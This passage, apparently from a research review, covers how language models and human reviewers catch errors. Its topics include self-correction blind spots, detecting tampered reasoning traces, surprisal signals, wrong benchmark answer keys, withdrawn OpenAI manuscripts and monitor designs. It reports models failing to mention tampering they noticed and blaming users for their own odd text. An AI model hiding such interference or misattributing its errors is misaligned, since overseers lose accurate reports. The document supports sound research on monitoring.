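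"Wait" makes it unnatural to stop, and in ordinary writing it often introduces a second thought. However, every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Some of the improvement could come from models objecting more readily.

Newer models that reason at length had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B allows a fairly direct comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it got 4.5% right with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Some reasoning models write "Wait" without having it added. When QwQ-32B continued from an error in a solution to a grade-school problem, its first word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. All the models Tsui tested are now old, so current models may have smaller blind spots.

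Planted errors may exaggerate how much a model could fix by checking its own work. Tsui also collected mistakes that small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each mistake to the model that had made it, in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share that the models had the knowledge to catch, although a fresh attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked that knowledge, or it may have missed the error whether it appeared in its own output or in a user's message.

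*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly attributes the failures of four small open models mainly to not detecting errors while reasoning. But even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so detecting a mistake is often not enough to correct it.

### Noticing a changed trace

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked whether models can tell that someone has altered their reasoning. They tested GPT-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on graduate-level science questions, a mixed set of academic questions and competition mathematics. They collected each model's traces, altered half of them, and gave the traces back to the model as its own reasoning.

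The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that someone might have changed the trace, so the instructions in the main experiments said that this might or might not have happened. In one version of the test, all four models judged a complete trace. In the other, they received the first half of a trace, continued the reasoning and then gave a verdict. Half the traces were unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

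| Change | Effect on the argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Interrupts it | Generally the easiest change to detect |
| Delete the second half | Leaves it unfinished | Mostly no better than chance on the science and mixed questions |
| Substitute another model's trace | Often none, if that trace is sound | At best modestly above chance, sometimes below |
| Paraphrase the whole passage | None | Near chance, often below |
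| Delete one step | A gap, if the step mattered | Tested only for locating the change |
| Paraphrase one step | None | Tested only for locating the change |

Even with a warning, accuracy was usually only slightly above chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. No model was consistently best.

In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models how a trace had been changed and asked them to find the change. On the mixed questions, the models located the irrelevant sentence from 42.5% (GPT-oss-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B) of the time. They located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. Picking a step at random from a 50-step trace would succeed 2% of the time.

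The irrelevant sentence was always the same remark about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate, which stands out in the middle of a chemistry problem. A plausible intrusion was again much harder to notice. When the researchers instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy in judging whether the trace had changed fell well below 50%.

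The fall below 50% is odd, though, because a model that always answered "unchanged" would score 50%. Either the models flagged unaltered traces more often than altered ones, or the scoring counted some unusable replies as wrong, and accuracy alone does not show which. The result is good evidence that the models missed the relevant sentences, but the score does not measure how subtle those sentences were.

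### Changes that leave the reasoning sound

A model can reason well and still miss a paraphrase, because a paraphrase leaves the argument intact. "The discount applies because the order includes at least ten" is as good an argument as "the order is for ten or more, so the discount applies". The model has no original trace to compare with the altered one, so it can detect the change only if the new wording is unlike the text around it. Kimi K2.5 did this once, when its trace had explained each multiple-choice option with a sentence beginning "This means" and the paraphrased step broke the pattern.

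The low detection rate for deletions only weakly supports the prediction that omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because many of the deletions may not have created an error. Napa and colleagues removed steps at random, and long traces contain many restatements and repeated checks that the conclusion does not need. Kimi K2.5 found one deleted step because the trace went from option G straight to option I, but a missing restatement would leave no such clue. Even when the missing step matters, a model may fill the gap as it reads, as models did with phrases missing from software definitions.

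A model's failure to notice tampering therefore doesn't mean that it would accept a false step. Likewise, a model that correctly reports tampering may only have noticed an error. Qwen3-235B correctly reported one substituted trace as altered because the trace's calculation supported option D but its conclusion named option C. This contradiction was real, but it could just as well have been an ordinary mistake.

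Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models that were more capable than those Napa and colleagues could include. They took the models' harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and altered the models' text to argue for the other option. When asked whether anyone had inserted part of its text, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of the altered cases, depending on the kind of text, and in none of the unaltered ones. Under the most favourable prompting, it detected 95% of changes to its reasoning. Warning models in advance increased both detection and false alarms.

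Models rarely mentioned changes to their reasoning unless asked, and noticing a change had little to do with resisting it. In 25% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without reporting interference. In another 11%, it reported the interference but still gave the altered preference. An overseer who relies on the model to report tampering would miss the first group, and one who looks only for a changed answer would wrongly assume that the model noticed nothing in the second.

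### Surprise that models do not report

A model's probabilities may reflect something odd that its text does not mention. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured both in 19 open models. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions, such as the capital of Australia. Whenever the model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Three of the 19 models then judged whether each reply remarked on anything strange.

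Cetoli measured surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given the text before it:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the word)

Cetoli measured surprisal in nats. A word to which the model gave a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a word at 1% has 4.6 nats. The substituted word itself would obviously be surprising, so Cetoli averaged surprisal over only the next eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared the result with the model's average over an undisturbed answer to the same question.

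| Model | Replies that remarked on the odd word | Replies that became incoherent or fixated | Replies with the right answer | Rise in surprisal, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 42% | 84% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 32% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |
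| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.06 |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. A rise of 0.54 nats means that the words a model went on to write were typically about 58% as probable as those in its undisturbed answers. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark on the odd word. The models with the largest rises in surprisal were not the ones that commented most, and the correlation between rise and comment rate across all 19, calculated from Cetoli's figures, is about −0.2.

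Some of the rise in surprisal may not be caused by the substitution. Words that follow "the" are often nouns, which are harder to predict than the average word. Cetoli compared their surprisal with the average for a whole answer, and acknowledges that comparing the same eight positions with and without the substitution would be more thorough. The smallest rises are therefore doubtful evidence that a model registered the substitution.

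When models did comment, they almost never said that one word had replaced another (fewer than 0.1% of replies). Qwen2.5-72B, whose answer about the days of the week contained a stray "rowboat", apologised and said it had meant to write something else. Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typing error in the user's question. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports the same tendency in models with a false belief about what the user had asked. Even after a warning, they explained the discrepancy away, often as the user's mistake. A model's explanation of why its text looks wrong is therefore poor evidence of what happened.

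The gap between the internal signal and the written report resembles a result from the Moses experiments, where people who missed the false name were still less confident than usual. It also suggests that someone with access to a model's probabilities could look for jumps in surprisal instead of relying on the model's report. But a step that is unexpected but correct can also raise surprisal. A subtle error probably raises it only a little, and a mistake the model made unprompted consists of words to which it assigned fairly high probability. Surprisal should therefore be better at exposing clumsy tampering than at finding the mistakes that overseers most need a model to catch.

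### Recognising one's own text

If models were familiar with their own reasoning, they should detect changes to it more easily than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues tested this by inserting the rainforest sentence into a model's own traces and other models' traces, or deleting the second half of them. On the 200 mixed questions, none of the four models showed a statistically significant difference in detection between the two. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. But the models had no consistent advantage on their own traces, and two did slightly better on other models' traces.

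Napa and colleagues conclude that the models relied on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. That makes sense for these two changes, because a sentence about the rainforest is out of place in any model's reasoning about chemistry, and half a solution looks unfinished regardless of who wrote it. A model's familiarity with its own style would help more in detecting a paraphrase, which this comparison did not include. The result also does not conflict with the finding that models accept more of their own wrong answers about medical images, because in that case the model had made the error itself and could repeat the misunderstanding behind it. In this comparison, the researchers made the changes.

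Models carry some information about authorship. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read replies that each of the five had written to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next words, and found that every model's entropy was lowest when it read its own replies. Llama 3.1 70B did not show this effect before it was trained as a chat assistant.

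However, a model does not seem to use this signal when asked whether it wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its reply. Its answer depended on whether the reply's topic matched the one it had planned to write about. Altering the stored plan could reverse the answer, but altering only the component related to surprise and entropy did not change it. This helps explain how a model can react internally to unfamiliar text and still call it its own. A paraphrase keeps to the planned topic, so this kind of comparison would not detect it.

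Explicit judgements can also depend on cues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues found that style and leftover formatting affected these judgements, and that some models were more likely to label programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the programming work it saw as not its own, including most of its own successes, so it would score well on a test containing only other models' work.

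### Missing examples of correction, or commitment to an answer

Tsui gives one of the two main explanations for why models correct a user's error but leave the same error in their own reply, attributing this blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", because people who write examples usually present a clean solution. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

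Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The average blind spot fell by 76%. On the grade-school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy after a user's error fell from about 65% to 56%, which also narrowed the gap between the two, but most of the narrowing came from the improvement on the model's own errors. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself more than it learned new facts. It is less clear whether the habit helps with natural errors, since other models that learned to correct planted errors did much worse on natural ones.

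*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also attributes the problem to training, because chat training rewards models far more for responding to users and tools than for checking their own reasoning. In small tests with 30 trials each, Qwen-72B accepted a false claim about mathematics 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or stored memory. When asked to audit its reasoning, the model usually worked through the problem again but rarely identified the false step.

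The other explanation is that a model becomes committed to an answer once it has given one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two-option questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B answered each question, received advice from a supposed second model with a stated accuracy, and could then change its answer. The researchers sometimes left its first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not. It never changed a visible answer when the advice contained no recommendation.

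Some of that difference is expected, because a model that cannot see its first answer may contradict it by accident. A control experiment addresses much of this concern. When the researchers said that the first answer came from another model, the model switched away from that answer at nearly the same rate whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). The bias therefore depended on the model treating the answer as its own.

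Simple copying does not explain the result either. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its earlier choice. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time when the one shown was wrong, compared with 8.8% when it was right. The model can evidently change an earlier answer when the error is obvious.

The models did not always keep to their answers. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should become about 63% sure when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have after such disagreement. Other models also give in too easily, and some judges accepted a false statement about which response they had chosen. Telling a model that it is wrong to make it check its reasoning may therefore lead it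 to abandon sound reasoning.

The two explanations fit different parts of the evidence. Missing examples best explain why a model fails to start a correction, since Tsui's models received no request to reconsider and a single word made most of them do so. Commitment better explains Gemma's behaviour, because it kept the answer it could see even though the instructions explicitly allowed it to change. The explanations may overlap, since training on polished answers could also produce commitment. Reasoning training does not appear to remove commitment entirely. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also kept its answers more often when it could see them, though Kumaran and colleagues tested it on only 150 questions per condition.

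## Case reports of errors found after release

Tests of checkers use errors that someone has already located. Outside the laboratory, someone usually notices a mistake after a company or research group has released the work and people have used it. Reports of these cases can reveal weaknesses in real checking arrangements that an experiment would not include.

### The withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

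On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

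One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a topic connected with the Hodge conjecture in geometry. Its file name includes the date 18 September 2026. If the model wrote it then, the error went unnoticed for nearly three weeks, less than a day of which was after the manuscript became public.

A wrong sign can be as plausible a substitution as the 20% discount in the notebook example. But someone found this error quickly, so a reader who worked through the argument may not have found it especially hard to notice.

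*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A formalised result has been rewritten in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. The error therefore escaped whatever review OpenAI carried out before release, but no proof checker had passed it.

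A formal check would very probably have exposed the wrong sign. The withdrawals are weak evidence for this, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code, and a single mistake in a random paper would probably have been in one of those anyway.

A paper can also come with Lean code even though no program has checked its main result. According to Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, 290 theorems have code, but in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture comes with a formal proof of one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and an incomplete formalisation is not evidence of an error. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside such a paper could easily trust an argument that no program has checked.

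OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, so some papers had gaps in their arguments and others had only minor faults. A spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair. In that statement, the spokesperson did not say whether an outside mathematician or someone at the company found the sign error.

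The quick withdrawal does not mean readers will find other errors as quickly. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is too scarce to vet so many dense manuscripts at once. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. Their worry about scarce attention applies most strongly to the papers without Lean code. If a program has checked the main theorem, readers mostly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. That can still be a lot of work, but it takes less than checking the whole proof.

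### A First Proof solution that OpenAI first believed

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had changed its mind about one of its model's proofs. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten research questions under the name First Proof. They had already proved the answers but kept their proofs encrypted for about a week so that models could not find them online.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and posted its attempts. After consulting experts, the company said that the attempts at problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. Within about a week, it concluded that the attempt at problem 2 was wrong, crediting the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

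In this case, readers could compare the attempt with an existing proof. Readers of the October manuscripts usually had no such proof, because most of the problems were open. An equally subtle error could therefore take longer to find in the later release.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, also attempted the First Proof questions. A majority of expert reviewers accepted six of its solutions, but the reviewers were not unanimous about problem 8, even though it had a known solution. Whether an attempt counts as a proof can depend on how much detail a reader requires, as it did when mathematicians disagreed about the short calculus argument.

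### Top scores for bad answers in UltraFeedback

Some errors survive because nobody reads the records where they are obvious. UltraFeedback, released in autumn 2023, is a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four model answers each. GPT-4 gave each answer a written critique and an overall score. Developers used the scores to train other models to prefer better answers.

About two months after the release, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the answers by score and read some of the top ones. Several answers with the maximum score of 10 were poor. GPT-4's critiques of them were sensible and highly negative, but the recorded scores were wrong. Argilla found hundreds of similar cases and reported the bug to the researchers who built the collection.

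By then, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, had used the scores to train a chat model called Zephyr. Zephyr did well on standard tests, so nobody could detect the bad labels from its results. This is consistent with Wu's experiments, in which reversing 10% of the labels barely changed a reward model's accuracy.

The error would have been obvious to anyone who saw a score of 10 beside a harsh critique. But a better reader would not have helped until someone decided to look at individual records. Sorting by score was an easy way to choose which ones to read.

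### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

An error in a benchmark's answer key can go unquestioned for a long time because the key is the standard for judging other answers. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and a monitor given the key checks against a wrong answer.

Yeadon and colleagues found 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers among 99 physics questions and reported them to the organisers. For their own study of monitors, they kept 79 of the questions and corrected the reference answers to 14 of those.

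Other questions had no single right answer. One, about metal fatigue, could be solved only by assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would lose the mark despite reasoning correctly. The question's author had probably filled in the missing assumption without noticing. Three other questions described imaginary universes too loosely to determine an answer. Yeadon and colleagues dropped faulty questions like these from the study.

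*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions by specialists in many fields. The organisers tested each submission on leading models, rejected those the models could answer, and then had experts review the rest. However, the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

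The test on models probably raised the share of wrong keys. A question with a wrong key almost always seems too hard for the models, because even a correct answer doesn't match the key. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of 10,000 submissions have wrong keys and that the models fail 10% of the sound questions. All 200 questions with wrong keys would pass the test, along with 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. About 17% of the surviving questions would then have wrong keys, up from 2%. A few minutes of expert review would have to catch these errors in questions that are difficult by design.

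Later results support this explanation. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed and repaired the benchmark, then tested eight models on both versions. On questions whose original wording or reference answer was wrong, average accuracy was 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs. Apparently, the models could already solve many of the questions they had failed under the original answer key.

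That increase is not independent proof that the new keys are right. The reviewers had several models attempt each question eight times and could see where the models disagreed with the key. This would tend to draw their attention to those keys, so some increase in the models' scores was likely. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk that they simply replaced the original answers with the models' answers.

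Reviews of the benchmark have reported very different amounts of error, partly because they counted different things.

| Review | Questions reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | About 29% had wrong or misleading answers |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% had wrong or unphysical reference answers |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% accepted unchanged, 46% revised, 28% left uncertain |

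FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for science, combined human review with automated analysis of the published literature. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two organisers, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%. The 46% in the last row includes revisions to ambiguous wording, formatting and faults in the worked solutions, so it is not the share of reference answers that were wrong.

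Even the questions that Zhai and colleagues accepted unchanged may have worked solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They accepted a question unchanged if its wording and final answer were sound, and used the worked solution mainly as supporting evidence. Their list of possible defects includes solutions that look correct but contain subtle errors. Such a solution could remain beside a correct answer, and anyone who later used it as a model of good reasoning would have to find the error themselves.

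The benchmark appeared in January 2025, and Yeadon and colleagues published their findings in September 2026. Some wrong keys may have gone uncorrected for about 20 months, although earlier reviews could have found some of them.

### Why a count of found errors is not an error rate

A single case is enough to show that a particular set of checks can fail. The wrong physics answer keys show that a test on leading models followed by brief expert review does not guarantee a correct answer, and Zephyr shows that a model can perform well after training on mislabelled data. Knowing how often such failures happen also requires knowing how many items were flawed and how many of those went unnoticed.

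Yeadon and colleagues came closest to measuring the rate of wrong answer keys, because they closely examined all 99 questions, whether or not anyone had complained about them. If those questions were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 25%. But they chose text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the rate may not apply to the rest of the benchmark. If they missed any wrong keys, the true rate is higher.

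The three OpenAI withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the release, but that figure is a poor guide to how many manuscripts contain errors, because it also depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely. The two hypothetical cases below lead to the same number of discovered errors.

| | Many errors, few readers | Few errors, many readers |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts with a serious error | 72 (10%) | 3.6 (0.5%) |
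| Share of manuscripts read closely | 5% | 100% |
| Share of errors that a close reader finds | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed manuscripts found, on average | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The calculation also assumes that people choose manuscripts to read at random. Mathematicians are more likely to study a paper on a famous conjecture, or one that affects their own work, than a paper on a minor result in a small field. Several papers can depend on the same construction, so finding one error can lead to several withdrawals, as happened with the sign error.

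Public cases, like data sets of natural errors, probably include too few subtle errors. In several of these cases, the finder could compare the flawed work with something else: the organisers' proof in First Proof, the critiques in UltraFeedback, and the published literature for the chemistry and biology questions. Readers often have nothing at hand that would reveal a missing step in a new proof or a flaw that still leads to the right answer. A checker that would have caught every public case could therefore still miss most of the errors not yet found.

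Whether an error becomes a case report also depends on how openly the developer corrects it. OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper, which made the mistake easy to study, while a developer that quietly replaced a faulty file would leave no case to report. A company with more public corrections may therefore have made more errors, attracted more readers or been more willing to admit its mistakes.

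## Trials of changes to the checking task

Staff at Argilla found the wrong UltraFeedback scores by sorting the records, and mathematicians could compare OpenAI's First Proof attempt with an existing proof. Both methods made the error easier to find than reading the text from start to finish. Researchers have also changed the checking task to make errors easier to find. Each change addresses a particular cause of missed errors, so it may not help with errors that people miss for other reasons.

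### Naming the types of error

A checker may overlook a missing step because it has not been instructed to look for one. *Critical or Compliant?* tested three prompts for a model judging the moal reasoning traces. With the first, generic prompt, the judge had to decide only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined omissions, contradictions and fabrications, and the judge had to identify which, if any, was present. The third added an instruction to check for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

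| Prompt | Sound traces flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Fabrications caught | d′, omissions | d′, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

With the list, the judge caught more errors of every kind and raised no more false alarms, so its sensitivity improved. Part of the gain for omissions probably came from telling the judge that a missing step counts as an error. That doesn't explain the gains for contradictions, which anyone would call errors.

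With the prompt aimed at omissions, the judge caught a few more of them, but d′ fell because false alarms rose so much. In 1,000 traces, 100 of them with an omission, the judge would find 11 more omissions than with the list and raise 270 more false alarms. It also caught fewer contradictions and fabrications, perhaps because it was concentrating on one category.

The comparison probably overstates how much the list helps. When the researchers built the test traces, a model judge using the same categories as the list checked each planted error, and they redid any edit that failed. A list can also help only with errors its author thought of.

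Instructions can also specify which comparisons a checker should make. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. Most contradicted something elsewhere in the manuscript, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts with either an ordinary prompt or one that told them to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures. They detected 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the more specific one.

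The study does not show whether the models became better at distinguishing errors from sound passages, because they reviewed the unaltered manuscripts only with the ordinary prompt. If they had wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages with that prompt, a rise to about 11% would explain the higher detection rate with no change in d′. Invented content was a risk with these models, since half of their text-only reviews described figures they had not received.

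*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined false alarms by having a panel judge what AI reviewers flagged in unaltered papers. A structured prompt had mixed effects. In astrophysics papers, the share of flags that were clearly false fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. In machine-learning papers, the share rose for every company's model. GPT-5.5's share rose even though its clearly false flags fell from 12 to 9, because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

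Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. For the leading models, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Someone using a model to check derivations can therefore expect to spend much of their time investigating errors that don't exist.

### Giving the reader better evidence

Some errors leave no sign in the trace, so reading it more carefully will not reveal them. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of the failed mathematics solutions contained no false equation. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, but made no other mistake. A detector that looked for signs such as false equations and unexplained numbers flagged 12% of solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan and 18.3% of correct solutions, so it did worse than guessing on this kind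 of error. To notice that the plan is wrong, a reader needs something outside the trace, such as the original problem or another solution.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether rewriting a model's explanation could supply that evidence. They defined error verifiability as how well an explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. Their measure, balanced verifiability, first has a rater judge each answer without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater then judges the answers with the explanations, and the measure averages the accuracy in the four groups:

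v_bal = ¼ (accuracy on wrong answers first misjudged + accuracy on wrong answers first judged correctly + accuracy on right answers first misjudged + accuracy on right answers first judged correctly)

As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, even if the model is usually right. However, the measure does not cover faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and a rater who rejects an answer for that reason scores lower.

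Three small models did most of the rating. In a separate study, explanations did not detectably help 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were 83.6% accurate when they saw only the answer and 80.9% accurate when they also saw the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote explanations by three small open models without changing the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest change in v_bal across the three models. Before the rewriting, their v_bal was between 0.63 and 0.78.

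| Rewriting | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | General knowledge | Questions that invite false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, professional style | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Simpler language | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
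| Comparison with other attempts | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Fact-checking by a stronger model | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style gave raters no new information about whether the answer was right. On grade-school mathematics, it made their judgments worse. Simpler language did the most harm, perhaps because cutting repetition also removed details that revealed mistakes.

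Rewriting explanations to sound less certain didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the least confident explanations first and varied how many they rewrote. If low confidence had reliably indicated errors, rewriting only some explanations should have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all of them or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

The two methods that worked added information. "Reflect-and-rephrase" compares an explanation with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. This helped raters reject wrong mathematics answers without making them worse at accepting right ones. It was unreliable on factual questions, where the attempts may not show which claim is true. Other attempts can also repeat a common misconception.

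"Oracle-rephrase" splits an explanation into separate claims, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and marks any that Claude finds false or cannot verify. It improved verifiability on both sets of factual questions. But the raters may have only followed the fact-checker's labels. If so, its mistakes would mislead them. No people rated the rewritten explanations, so it is unclear whether human readers would benefit.

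Making a model more accurate does not provide this evidence. Zhu and colleagues tracked one model through training. After preference training, raters' accuracy on the wrong answers they had first misjudged fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. More accurate models also tended to have a lower v_bal. These comparisons are imperfectly controlled, because the mistakes that remain after training may involve harder problems.

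### Hiding the answer until the steps are judged

Monitors often accept flawed reasoning when they believe its answer is right, as the false certificates showed. One way to prevent this is to have the checker judge the steps and record a verdict before seeing the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested most of this procedure on their physics solutions.

| What the monitor saw | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
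|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 61.9% | 34.5% |
| Whole solution and the correct answer | 83.6% | 24.3% |
| Whole solution, then the correct answer after a first verdict | 86.1% | 29.5% |
| One step at a time, no reference answer | about 58% | about 35% |

The figures are averages over eight monitors. The approximate ones follow from the reported balanced accuracy and share of missed errors.

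In the third condition, monitors gave a verdict, then saw the answer and could revise it. Models sometimes change a verdict just because they are asked again, so the control trials included a second look without the answer. Compared with the control, seeing the answer increased the share of flags that monitors withdrew by 41.4 percentage points for sound solutions and 18.9 points for right-answer flaws. Withdrawing a flag was correct only when the solution was sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly selective, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags about equally often whether or not the reasoning was sound.

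A safer rule would let a wrong answer add an alarm but never let a right answer cancel one. Yeadon and colleagues did not test this rule, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If Claude Fable 5 kept all its first verdicts and a program also flagged every wrong answer, the hit rate would rise from 72.6% to about 85%. The false-alarm rate would stay at 3.9%, assuming the reference answers were right, and d′ would rise from 2.4 to about 2.8. The combination would still catch only about a third of the flaws that leave the final answer right, because comparing answers cannot detect them.

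The rule would also limit the damage from a wrong answer key, because the checker would no longer withdraw its objection to a faulty solution just because the answer matched the key. A wrong key would still cause a false alarm when a sound solution conflicted with it, so it makes sense to record alarms about the reasoning separately from alarms about the answer.

Monitors that read a whole solution could see its conclusion even when they had no reference answer. The conclusion alone was not hidden in any test, so its effect on the monitors is unknown.

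Having people commit to an answer first does not stop them from deferring to a model later. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer four difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time, and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time.

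Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but they did not do reliably better overall, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. The participants knew little about the subjects, so their first answers were close to guesses. An expert who had found a specific faulty step might be harder to sway, but the first verdict should still be kept on record.

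### Checking one step at a time

In the step-by-step version of the physics test, Yeadon and colleagues counted a solution as flagged if a monitor flagged any step. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and its judgements were independent, it would wrongly flag about 10% of sound ten-step solutions. At 5% per step, it would wrongly flag about 40%.

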